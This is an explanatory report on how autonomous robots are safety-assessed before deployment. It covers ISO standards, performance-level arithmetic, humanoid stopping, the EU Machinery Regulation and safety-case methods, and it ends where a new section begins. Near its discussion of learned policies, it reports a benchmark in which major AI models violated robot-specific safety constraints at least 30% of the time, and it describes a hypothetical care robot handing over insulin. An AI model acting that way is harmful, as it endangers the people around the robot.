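# Safety assessment of autonomous robots before deployment: what engineering certification can and cannot establish

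## What is assessed before a robot is deployed, and by whom

Assessing a robot's safety means finding out, before it operates among people, what harm it could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are good enough. For a long time, the usual safeguard for industrial robots was a fence that kept people out while the arm moved. A fence doesn't work for a robot that carries medicine along a hospital corridor, because the robot has to move among the people it serves.

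An autonomous system, in the simplest definition, is one that can operate independently of human control. Such systems are not new, and some have good safety records. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Self-driving cars and robots that share a factory floor with workers operate in much less controlled surroundings. For these newer systems, McDermid and colleagues add to the definition that the setting is complex, changing or only partly observable, and that the objectives "can only be partially, or implicitly, defined". The vague objectives are probably the harder problem for an assessor, whose job is to compare a product with a statement of what it should do.

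### Kinds of robot, and what each decides for itself

The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary standard (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism "with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the robot's current state and sensing, without human intervention. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and even a welding arm has a little. A draft revision from ISO classifies robots by mechanical structure (manipulator, mobile platform, wearable) and separately by intended use (industrial, service, medical). For safety, it is more useful to ask which decisions a robot makes without a person.

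A fixed robot arm is bolted to the floor, its program sets where it moves, and it may choose only which part to grasp next. A mobile robot, such as a delivery cart, chooses its route and speed and encounters whatever is in its way.

A humanoid is harder to assess because its task can't be inferred from its body. McDermid and colleagues point out that a care robot in a retirement home may be physically the same machine as one in a factory, but with different hazards and different remedies. Humanoids also complicate the long-standing safety practice of cutting the power when something goes wrong, which stops an arm with brakes but makes a biped fall over, possibly onto someone.

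A swarm is a group of robots without central control, whose joint behaviour comes from local interactions. According to Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, each robot typically picks its next action from its own sensing and perhaps from messages passed by its neighbours. Warehouse fleets, by contrast, are usually centrally controlled. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, describe systems in which one central planner routes hundreds of robots. Engineers can check a central planner's behaviour against a formal specification, but Zhou and Hunt write that decentralised swarm behaviour is hard to certify in this way.

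Finally, a self-reconfiguring robot consists of modules that can detach and reattach, so it can autonomously change its own shape. Swanbeck, Salfity and colleagues (2026) describe the advantage of this in *Recompositional Robotics*. The makers of a fixed-body robot commit to certain design variables when they build it, while a reconfigurable robot leaves them open until it meets the actual task. Leaving these variables open also makes the robot harder to test.

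### The vocabulary, in one hospital corridor

This example uses an invented delivery cart, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. The cart carries linen and medicine, has a laser scanner and a soft bumper, and travels at one metre per second.

A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. In this case, it is the cart moving with a person in its path. Electropedia's entry *hazard* (2013), from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term more broadly as a "potential source of harm". *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, as in Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013). A bruised shin every month and a broken hip every ten years are both risks of this cart, and the definition does not determine which is worse.

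*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the scanner, brakes, bumper and speed limit have reduced it. The cart will still hit a patient who steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead, because it cannot stop in that distance and the bumper only softens the impact.

The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions under which the safety claim is meant to hold, such as a particular corridor, a dry floor and a load of up to 40 kilograms. Leaving this domain is itself a safety problem. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay inside their intended domain, and they want developers to show how the system stays safe outside it.

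*Verification* means checking that a system, or a model of it, meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means checking that the system does what is needed of it in the real conditions of use. People mix the two up constantly, so here is a case where they come apart. Suppose the requirement is that the cart stops within one metre of detecting a person on a dry floor. Stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes act plus the distance covered while braking:

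d = v·t + v²/(2a)

With a speed v of 1 metre per second, a reaction time t of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration a of 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres to stop, so it passes verification. If a cleaner then mops the floor and the available deceleration halves, the cart needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres. It still meets its requirement as written, but it runs into people. Only validation would catch this. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists design reviews, integration tests and user trials among the techniques for validation, and any of the three might have revealed the problem with wet floors.

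*Assurance* means all the planned activities, including verification and validation, that give justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. *Certification* is a narrower term, meaning a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a named standard or rule. If the rule covers only dry floors, a correctly certified robot can still be dangerous in a wet corridor.

### The V-model and what it takes for granted

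Engineers traditionally do this work in a fixed order, which they draw as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through system design to component design, and the build is at the bottom. The right arm runs up through the tests to release at the top, with each test drawn at the same height as the design step it checks.

For the cart, the requirement at the top left is the one-metre stop. The system design sets two limits to meet it, a reaction time of at most 0.2 seconds and braking of at least 1 metre per second squared. The component design translates these limits into a response time for the scanner and a force for the brakes. After the build, someone tests the scanner and the brakes separately against those two figures, then the assembled braking system against the system limits, then the whole cart, with a dummy in the corridor, against the one-metre requirement. If a test fails,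 the team goes back across to the design step at the same level.

The sequence is still useful, even for swarms. Winfield and colleagues propose a lifecycle that runs from a requirements specification through design to simulation trials, trials with real robots and the interface their human supervisors use, and verification and validation of both the individual robot and the swarm. Failed tests lead back to design. They describe this as a conventional engineering lifecycle with an added layer of ethical governance. But the V-model rests on three assumptions, each of which is harder to satisfy for autonomous robots.

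Testing a robot against its specification assumes that the specification is complete, because a test can only reveal departures from what somebody wrote down. McDermid and colleagues observe that a person asked to drive from York to London fills in the missing detail along the way, whereas developers of an autonomous system leave this to a machine that lacks a human's understanding of the world. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because developers train the system on examples and never state the objective directly. A hospital cart whose specification requires it to stop for people would comply by stopping in the middle of a corridor, even if a resuscitation team were running towards it with a trolley that needed the full width. McDermid and colleagues also say that a driverless car's safety concept should cover giving way to the emergency services, and note that the cars do not always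 do so.

Certification assumes that the product tested is the product used. A robot's software, computer, body and settings are all part of that product, and a change to one can invalidate a test of the others. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) ran the same decentralised code on three swarms: tabletop robots, small drones, and human-sized mobile robots with arms. In a behaviour called Fireworks, the robots move out from the centre of the group and back. All three swarms produced the group pattern, but one cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12.0 on the tabletop ones and 26.9 on the drones.

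Most of the gap between the large robots and the drones arises because the program counts control steps, not seconds. A cycle took about 158 steps on both, but the large robots ran 21 steps a second and the drones 5.9. This only changes the tempo on a stage, but in the hospital it could break a safety requirement. Suppose the cart waits for four control steps to confirm that it has seen a person before it brakes. At 20 steps a second, it waits 0.2 seconds and stops in 0.7 metres, as before. If the same code runs on a cheaper computer that manages only 5.9 steps a second, the wait grows to about 0.68 seconds and the stopping distance to about 1.18 metres, so the cart fails the requirement.

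The assumption is even weaker for robots that are modified during use. In a disaster-response exercise at a working nuclear reactor facility, Swanbeck and colleagues changed the equipment on a four-legged robot twice during a mission, taking 2 minutes 16 seconds and 3 minutes 19 seconds. They want future robots to accept modules that did not exist when the robot first went into service, which no test before release could have included.

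The V-model assumes that a whole system can be understood from its parts. Its right arm moves from testing components to testing the complete machine, which does much to keep testing affordable. This assumption can fail when robots interact. If three carts meet at a fire door and each is programmed to yield to the others, all three wait and block the door, even though each has passed every test. Winfield and colleagues write that ordinary engineering treats group behaviour that nobody programmed into the individual members as a bug to fix, whereas in a swarm it is the desired function.

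McDermid and colleagues argue that the principles of established safety engineering, such as the search for single points of failure, still hold, but that autonomy calls for additional methods. That seems right for the hospital cart, where each problem above is fairly easy to remedy once someone has thought of it. It is much less clear whether it also holds for a swarm, whose desired behaviour exists only at the level of the group.

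### Who does the assessing

The **maker** is the first to assess a robot, and often the only one. For many ordinary machines, the maker assesses its own product and signs a declaration that it meets the rules. European product law allows this for most machinery. The maker knows the design better than any outsider will, but it also has a commercial interest in approving it.

An independent test body examines a sample and its documents against a named standard, which the law or the manufacturer's customers may require. Its strengths are its distance from the manufacturer and its routine procedures. It can vouch only for the sample it received, and only against the standard it applied.

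A **regulator** has legal authority over a product. Some regulators must approve a product before anyone uses it, as with airliners, while others mostly intervene afterwards and can order it off the market. According to Winfield and colleagues, regulation requires a relevant law, a regulator, and standards against which the regulator can demand compliance. The standards are the weak point for autonomous robots. McDermid and colleagues find that standards for autonomous systems generally set goals without giving objective criteria for compliance, and they acknowledge that their own method doesn't specify how much evidence is enough either. Without such criteria, an assessor has to judge an argument, which developers usually present as a safety case, rather than just check measurements.

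The **firm that installs the robot**, which outsiders tend to forget, also assesses it. A robot arm's safety can't be fully assessed until it has a tool and a location, because an arm holding a blade presents different hazards from the same arm holding a sponge. The installer is often the first of the four parties to see the floor where the robot will work.

In the hospital, the work might be divided like this. The maker declares that the cart conforms, and its manual excludes use on wet floors. The test laboratory measures the brakes on dry vinyl. The installer maps the route one afternoon, when the corridor is dry, and the regulator first hears of the cart after an accident. Everyone has done defensible work, but nobody has asked when the cleaners will wet the floor.

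### How far swarms and self-reconfiguring robots have got

In a January 2025 article, Winfield and colleagues wrote that they knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm in the real world, only demonstrations, mostly from research projects. They cited a forecast that swarms would be used in agriculture, inspection and military support by 2030, and in cities within ten years.

The clearest change since then has been in warfare. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist, reports that several Ukrainian suppliers already field swarming systems on a small scale. One of them, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and the company says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three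 years away, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale.

These systems differ widely in how much they behave as a swarm. In the Ukrainian examples, a human operator finds or picks the targets. Russian V2U drones work more like a queue. Each has wings of a different colour and takes its target according to its place in the order. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the order and take its followers with it, so the group can go wrong even when no part is broken. These examples are of little use to a civilian assessor, because a record of hitting targets is not evidence of safety around bystanders.

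The word "swarm" needs a closer look in civilian claims. *Unbox Robotics partners with Budde Group to expand warehouse automation in Europe* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that an Indian maker of parcel-sorting robots has joined with a German logistics-technology firm to sell to European retailers and logistics companies. One of the article's tags is "swarm intelligence", but a tag does not establish that the robots coordinate without a central planner, and central planning is common in warehouses.

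Swarms with plainly decentralised control are still confined to special settings, such as stage performances and laboratory tests. Imran and colleagues have spent two years putting their swarms on stage before public audiences. Abeywickrama and colleagues designed a swarm to run the cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, and tested it with five robots in a laboratory arena 3.7 metres square. *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms* (Nandi, 2026) describes controlled experiments with FloatForm, a set of small boats that assemble themselves into larger structures. FloatForm combines some central planning with control on board each boat. The statement of January 2025 therefore still appears to hold in late 2026 for civilian swarms without central control, and an assessor has no accident record from comparable products to start from.

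Swarming may well reach ordinary workplaces through mixed control like FloatForm's. Zhou and Hunt propose fleets that follow a central planner while conditions allow and switch to swarming when, for example, the planner is overloaded or radio contact fails. They have shown the switching only in simulation, and only for overload. They also point out that neither mode's guarantees apply while some robots have switched and others have not. A certifier would have to address this problem.

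Self-reconfiguring robots are at an earlier stage. Swanbeck and colleagues judge that modular products are still mostly confined to research, apart from occasional modular tooling in industry. Even in their own field trials, people made the physical changes. In one search-and-rescue deployment, the robot worked out a new configuration in under seven seconds, changed its own software, and then sent instructions for the hardware changes to a human teammate's augmented-reality headset.

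## What a certificate of conformity states

A certificate of conformity states that a named product met a named standard, not that the product is safe. Readers usually infer that it is safe, and for ordinary machines they are mostly right, but the inference depends on several further assumptions.

Three standards matter most for robots. ISO publishes all three, though it certifies nothing itself and leaves that to test bodies.

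ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its current edition dates from 2025. Part 1 applies to the robot as the maker sells it, and Part 2 applies to the finished installation, including its tool and surroundings. A certificate to Part 1 therefore does not establish whether the robot is safe once an installer fits a blade to the arm.

ISO 13482 covers service robots. Its 2014 edition deals with personal care robots, such as mobile household helpers, wearable devices that help people move, and machines that carry a person.

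ISO 13849 is different because it applies to a safety function, meaning a part of the control system meant to prevent a specified harm. Examples include an emergency stop and the circuit that brakes the hospital cart when its scanner detects a person. A robot can have a dozen safety functions, so a buyer told that a robot "has ISO 13849" should ask which function the claim covers.

### From failure rate to performance level

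ISO 13849-1 assigns each safety function a *performance level* from a to e, with e the highest. The level depends mainly on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which leaves the function unable to act when needed. An emergency stop that halts the machine for no reason is a safe failure. Level c requires a probability of dangerous failure below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, level d below 10⁻⁶ and level e below 10⁻⁷. The manufacturer's risk assessment or a product standard such as ISO 10218 determines the level each function needs.

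Engineers calculate rates this low from component data, because measuring them by waiting for failures would take too long. Take a contactor, an electrically operated switch that cuts power to a motor. If it sticks closed once in 100 years on average, its dangerous failure rate is 1/(100 × 8,760), or about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only good enough for level c. Adding a second contactor in series helps, because the motor then keeps running only if both stick. Monitoring also helps, because the controller can detect the first failure and stop the machine before the second. The calculation must also allow for causes that could make both contactors fail at once.

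*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete example. It reproduces Siemens's published figures for an emergency stop on a conventional machine, in dangerous failures per hour, under ISO 13849-1 and a parallel standard, IEC 62061.

| Part of the stop chain | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
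| Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The failure rates of the three parts add up because a dangerous failure in any one part disables the stop. Their total, 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, is well below 10⁻⁷, so the function reaches level e. If 10,000 such machines ran day and night, together they would average about two dangerous failures every three years, and a failure would hurt someone only if it coincided with an emergency.

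The right-hand column shows the same two contactors coming out five times worse under the second method. They get the top grade under both methods, so the difference has no practical effect here, but it shows how much the figure depends on modelling assumptions. The figure also covers only random hardware failures. ISO 13849 addresses design mistakes through rules on how engineers write, test and validate the system, but does not quantify those mistakes.

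### Why people value standards

Defenders of this system value standards as a record of lessons from past accidents. For example, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine; someone has to restart it deliberately. A standard gives this rule to designers who might not think of it because they have never seen a colleague reach into a stopped machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, similarly requires the European Commission to consider accident data from at least the preceding four years, along with known defects and serious "close calls", when it decides which machines need stricter assessment.

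Standards also let buyers compare manufacturers without studying their circuit diagrams. If a buyer asks two suppliers for a stop function at performance level d, both calculate the level in the same way. Standards probably matter most to small firms, few of which could work out their own safety engineering from first principles. According to the European Union, small and medium-sized firms make up about 98% of companies in the machinery sector.

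This argument works well for presses, saws and fixed arms, which have decades of accidents to learn from. It is weaker for a type of robot that has hardly been used, because there are few lessons to record yet.

### From "conforms" to "safe"

A conforming robot is safe in a particular place only if the standard covers the robot's hazards, the certified functions control those hazards, the robot has a safe state to enter, and the site matches what the standard and the maker assumed.

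Coverage is incomplete because standards divide robots by type and workplace. A proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps for robots that have to balance themselves. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings, and ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots. A humanoid that walks around a factory is therefore not fully covered by any of them. None of these standards sets requirements for how a swarm of robots behaves together.

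Some hazards also fall outside what these standards measure. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue that the ISO robot standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises when it should decline to act. Their company promotes its own certification scheme, so it has an interest in finding a gap, but their example is fair. If a care home resident asks a robot for insulin, the robot could hand it over within every force limit when it should have called a nurse.

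Engineers question the safe state less than any other assumption. For most machines, it is a standstill with the power off. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines Stop Category 0 as the immediate removal of power. This state has the advantage of needing no energy or computation to maintain, so an arm with its brakes on stays where it is even if its computers crash.

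A certified function can work reliably without controlling the hazard. Suppose the hospital cart's scanner and brakes reach level e, which means they will almost never fail to act. On a wet floor, the cart still stops too late even though both work as designed.

A certificate's relevance also depends on where the robot is used. In a working draft for industrial mobile robots, ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is excluded or restricted. A hospital corridor during visiting hours doesn't fit that definition. If a robot certified to such a standard were used there, its certificate would still be valid, but it would not support the claim that the robot is safe in that corridor.

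### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A balancing humanoid most clearly violates the assumption about the safe state, because it falls if someone cuts the power. Its safe state is standing still, which requires its motors, sensors and balancing software to all keep working. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, call this the "fail-passive gap".

An August 2026 feasibility study examined how far conventional safety engineering could get with a commercial humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot worked in a partly enclosed cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried a one-inch cube between two points along a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side. If a person broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand.

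Everything up to the sending of that command used certified components, and engineers can evaluate it with established methods. In the conventional Siemens example, the last link is the pair of contactors, with 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In the humanoid, an ordinary commercial computer receives the command instead, and the manufacturer's proprietary balancing policy has to carry it out. Ding and colleagues have no failure rate for either, so they have no figure for the complete stop. They note that the Siemens numbers only illustrate the method, and that the certified components in their own cell would need a separate calculation.

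The gap also affects the arithmetic for placing the light curtain. ISO 13855, the standard on the placement of protective equipment, sets the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

S = K·T + C

K is a person's approach speed, fixed at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1.0 second for the robot's mechanical stop. Even with C at zero, the distance is about 1.8 metres, more than the width of the cell.

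The true worst case is probably longer. The total of 1.1 seconds includes at most 39 milliseconds for the wireless link, but the timer that detects a lost connection can allow up to 192 milliseconds. With that figure, T is about 1.27 seconds and the distance about 2 metres. The team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot never fell, and it reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, which is consistent with the longer time. Twelve successes are encouraging but far too few to support a failure rate like that of the contactors. Results on stopping distance and reliability were still to come.

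A quicker stop isn't necessarily safer, because braking too hard can tip the robot too far to recover its balance. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if the stop command arrives mid-step, it generally has to finish placing its foot first. The distance calculation therefore has to use the worst moment in the robot's stride. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, in which case its speed has to be added to the person's.

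Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this behaviour to a Stop Category 1, a controlled stop under power, after which the power is cut. But this robot needs power to remain standing, so its behaviour seems closer to a Stop Category 2, in which the power stays on after the stop.

### Why the learned part stays outside the certificate

The program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements is called a policy, and for many modern robots developers train it from data or simulated practice. Engineers usually keep a learned policy outside the certified part. The calculation in ISO 13849 needs a rate of dangerous failures, which for a contactor comes from data on how many switching cycles wear it out. A neural network's mistakes depend on the situations it encounters rather than on wear, so any failure rate per hour would change with the floor, the load and the people nearby. A reviewer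 also can't find errors by reading millions of numerical weights, as they can by reading a short stop program.

The usual solution is to put a simple certified function around the policy, in which a separate circuit limits the speed or cuts the power whatever movement the policy produces. This works well for a fixed arm, because the stop does not depend on the policy, but much less well for a humanoid that needs the policy to balance, because the stop then relies on the same policy whose mistakes it is supposed to protect people from.

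Ding and colleagues describe using another neural network as a monitor. It learns to predict whether the robot can still stop without falling, and triggers the stop before it is too late. They expect this to reduce the risk, but the monitor also learns from data, so it does not by itself provide a failure rate that a certifier could accept.

Even if a robot's stop works well, nobody has assessed what its policy does within the permitted limits. A certified speed limit does not prevent a robot from slowly putting a box down on someone's hand. If the light curtain triggers while the Siemens robot is handling its one-inch cube, the cube may end up in an unpredictable position. That hardly matters with a cube, but it would with a pan of hot oil. Certifying the stop also does not assess the AI models that some robots use to plan their tasks. Eide and Holt cite a Google DeepMind benchmark on which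 every major model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated safety constraints specific to a robot's body at least 30% of the time. Those models are from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a certificate for the emergency stop would not show the difference.

### The standard for balancing robots

ISO is preparing a standard for robots of this kind, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots "with actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, still under review by ISO's committee before a wider vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, which points to publication in 2028.

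According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft leaves out hazards from freezers, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites and dangerous loads such as molten metal, among others. It also leaves out hazards related to specific hygiene requirements, which are common in hospitals and food plants. The standard is for industrial environments, so it won't cover homes, although Eide and Holt report that the company 1X is already shipping a two-legged household robot.

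China is planning its own standards. Its draft plan for humanoid standards dates from August 2026 and does not yet give certifiers anything to test against.

Once ISO 25785-1 exists, certifiers will be able to hold different humanoids to the same requirements, which would be progress. But a standard can only specify what evidence a maker must produce. Someone will still have to find a convincing way to produce that evidence for a balancing policy.

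### What European law requires

In the European Union, the law sets the safety requirements, and following a standard is one way to meet them. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. If a maker follows a harmonised standard (a European standard the Commission has listed for this purpose), authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the maker chooses another technical solution, it must show in its technical file that the solution meets the requirements. Either way, the maker signs a declaration that the machine's fulfilment of the requirements "has been demonstrated" and takes responsibility for compliance, while liability law determines who pays for an injury.

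Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions to the maker's self-assessment. The six categories in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such safety systems built in. Part B includes saws, presses and devices that detect people. Makers can assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

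Neither part lists robots as such. The maker of the hospital cart can therefore do its own assessment if the cart uses a conventional laser scanner. If the maker replaces the scanner with a camera system that detects people and keeps learning while in use, a notified body has to examine that system, but not the rest of the cart. The European Union's reason for the stricter treatment is that the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of such systems could make harm more likely and more severe.

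The Regulation also makes specific demands of machines with self-evolving behaviour:

- The risk assessment has to include hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, if the maker can foresee them when the machine goes on sale.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems have to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
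- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

For all machines, the maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly applies during any learning phase too. For example, a cart may learn which corridors are busy at noon, but not to start braking later.

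The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes programmed functions. Many robots use a network that developers trained beforehand and then froze. A maker could argue that such a network needs no assessment by a notified body because it doesn't change in service. An authority could reply that nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. The answer matters because a frozen network is much easier to test than one that keeps changing, and makers have good reason to prefer it.

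The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems that perform safety functions in products as high-risk and sets requirements for them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives examples from machinery, including automatic collision avoidance and vision systems that detect people. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act so that most of its high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's own high-risk rules apply to AI in other products, such as toys or lifts, from the same date.

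*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amending articles, lists quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents among the requirements that the Commission has to carry over. In the meantime, if a maker follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act, authorities will presume that its AI system meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about eighteen months from January 2027, therefore, AI in robots will be covered mainly by the Regulation's existing requirements.

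Those requirements are hard to apply to a balancing humanoid. A machine normally has to cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped, but this rule doesn't apply to the travelling function of mobile machines, which probably exempts a humanoid's legs. Other rules are harder to avoid. A power interruption must not cause a hazardous situation, and a machine must be stable enough not to fall over during any action. If its shape doesn't make it stable enough, the European Union requires a means of anchorage, which would defeat the purpose of a walking robot.

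If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the Regulation requires it only to come as close as possible. A humanoid manufacturer would probably have to rely on this provision. Unless the robot's balancing policy performs a safety function and counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer would also judge whether it had come close enough, and the authorities could object only once the robot was on the market.

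## The safety case and its weak points

A manufacturer that says it has come as close as it can to a legal requirement has to give its reasons. Engineers usually set out these reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

The safety case has to explain why a patient in the corridor is safe enough around the hospital cart. It can use a test report and a certificate as evidence, but neither provides that explanation. The test report records, for example, that the cart stopped within 0.7 metres on dry vinyl in each of 30 test runs. The certificate states that the cart's braking function meets performance level d.

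Operators of petrochemical plants and other facilities already must submit a safety case to a regulator (Sujan et al., 2016). The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps for one, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). A safety case for an autonomous robot also has to cover decisions that a person used to make.

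### A safety case for the hospital cart

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Each type of element in the argument has its own shape, such as a rectangle for a claim and a circle for a piece of evidence. A solid arrow means "supported by", and a hollow one means "in the context of". The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, gives a six-step method for building the diagram from the top down.

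Suppose that the cart's maker has learned about the wet floors and lowered the top speed from 1 to 0.8 metres per second. On a wet floor, the cart now needs 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8 metres to stop. The safety case could go like this:

1. The team states its top claim, which GSN calls a goal: "The cart is acceptably safe for carrying linen and medicine on Ward 4."
2. It adds the context in which the claim should hold. One context element gives the operating domain: the ward's main corridor, wet or dry vinyl, loads of up to 40 kilograms. Another defines "acceptably safe", perhaps as no more dangerous than a porter with a trolley.
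3. It chooses a strategy, which explains how smaller claims will support the big one. Here the strategy is to deal with each hazard in turn.
4. It states what the strategy relies on. A context element points to the list of hazards: a person in the cart's path, a blocked fire door, a falling load. An assumption says that all credible hazards have been identified.
5. It writes a sub-claim for each hazard and splits it further where necessary. For the person in the path, the team claims that the scanner detects anyone at least a metre ahead, that the cart then stops within a metre, that the stop function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, and that the bumper prevents serious injury if someone steps out closer than that. The team has not yet worked out the fire door, so it marks that claim with a hollow diamond, meaning "undeveloped".
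6. It attaches evidence, which GSN calls solutions: detection trials, braking trials on wet and dry vinyl with a full load, the failure-rate calculation under ISO 13849, and impact tests with a dummy.

An arrow from sub-claims to a claim means that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish it. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath them, so if the hospital lays carpet, the team has to recheck the whole argument.

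An assumption in GSN is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and the one in step 4 is the standard's own example. SCSC also says that drawing an argument does not make it true. The notation lets a reviewer point to one circle and ask whether the braking trials used worn tyres. It works for any subject, and some researchers use it for ethical arguments.

### What the guidance for autonomous systems asks for

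If the maker replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people, the claim about detection needs different evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process for producing that evidence and GSN patterns for presenting it.

AMLAS has six stages. Developers start by describing what the network does in the cart and which hazards it could contribute to. They then set requirements for its performance and robustness, such as how often it must detect a person three metres away and whether it must do so in dim light. The third stage concerns the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a hospital, pictures of healthy adults standing up would not be enough, because people there use wheelchairs and sometimes lie on the floor. The remaining stages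 cover training the network, verifying it, and checking that it still works once it is part of the robot.

Applying AMLAS to even one component takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system, lists 34 items of safety evidence in the full process.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples before release and it does not learn in service. A humanoid's balancing policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the requirements stage could inform the choice of reward, but a developer would have to work out much of the rest. Researchers have adapted AMLAS to swarms.

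The York group's guidance for a whole robot, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), has eight phases, described by McDermid and colleagues. Developers define where the robot will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and write a "safe operating concept", an abstract account of how the robot will stay safe in normal and difficult conditions. They turn this into safety requirements and a design, using AMLAS for any learned parts. They then examine what happens when components fail and when the robot leaves its operating domain, and finally verify the result.

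SACE has developers look for hazards one scenario at a time because a single general list is unrealistic in a complex setting. For the cart, the scenarios might include a shift change, a night with dimmed lights, and a fire alarm. At the end of each phase, the developers fill in a GSN pattern with the documents they have just produced.

The pattern for the first phase includes the claim that the operating context "completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation", which is a strong claim to make about a hospital. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for domains that are complex but known, which seems to exclude a robot sent into a collapsed building.

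The first edition of UL 4600, published by the American organisation UL as *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case based on claims and provides long lists of prompts for topics the case should address. UL wrote the prompts for self-driving road vehicles and expected many of them to suit other ground robots, but didn't specifically try to cover those robots. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Engineers still use the standard, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with a newer standard for automated driving.

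UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements in the scope text as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. UL expects design teams to add items of their own, and a maker of hospital carts would have to add quite a few.

### Five principles, and what machine learning does to them

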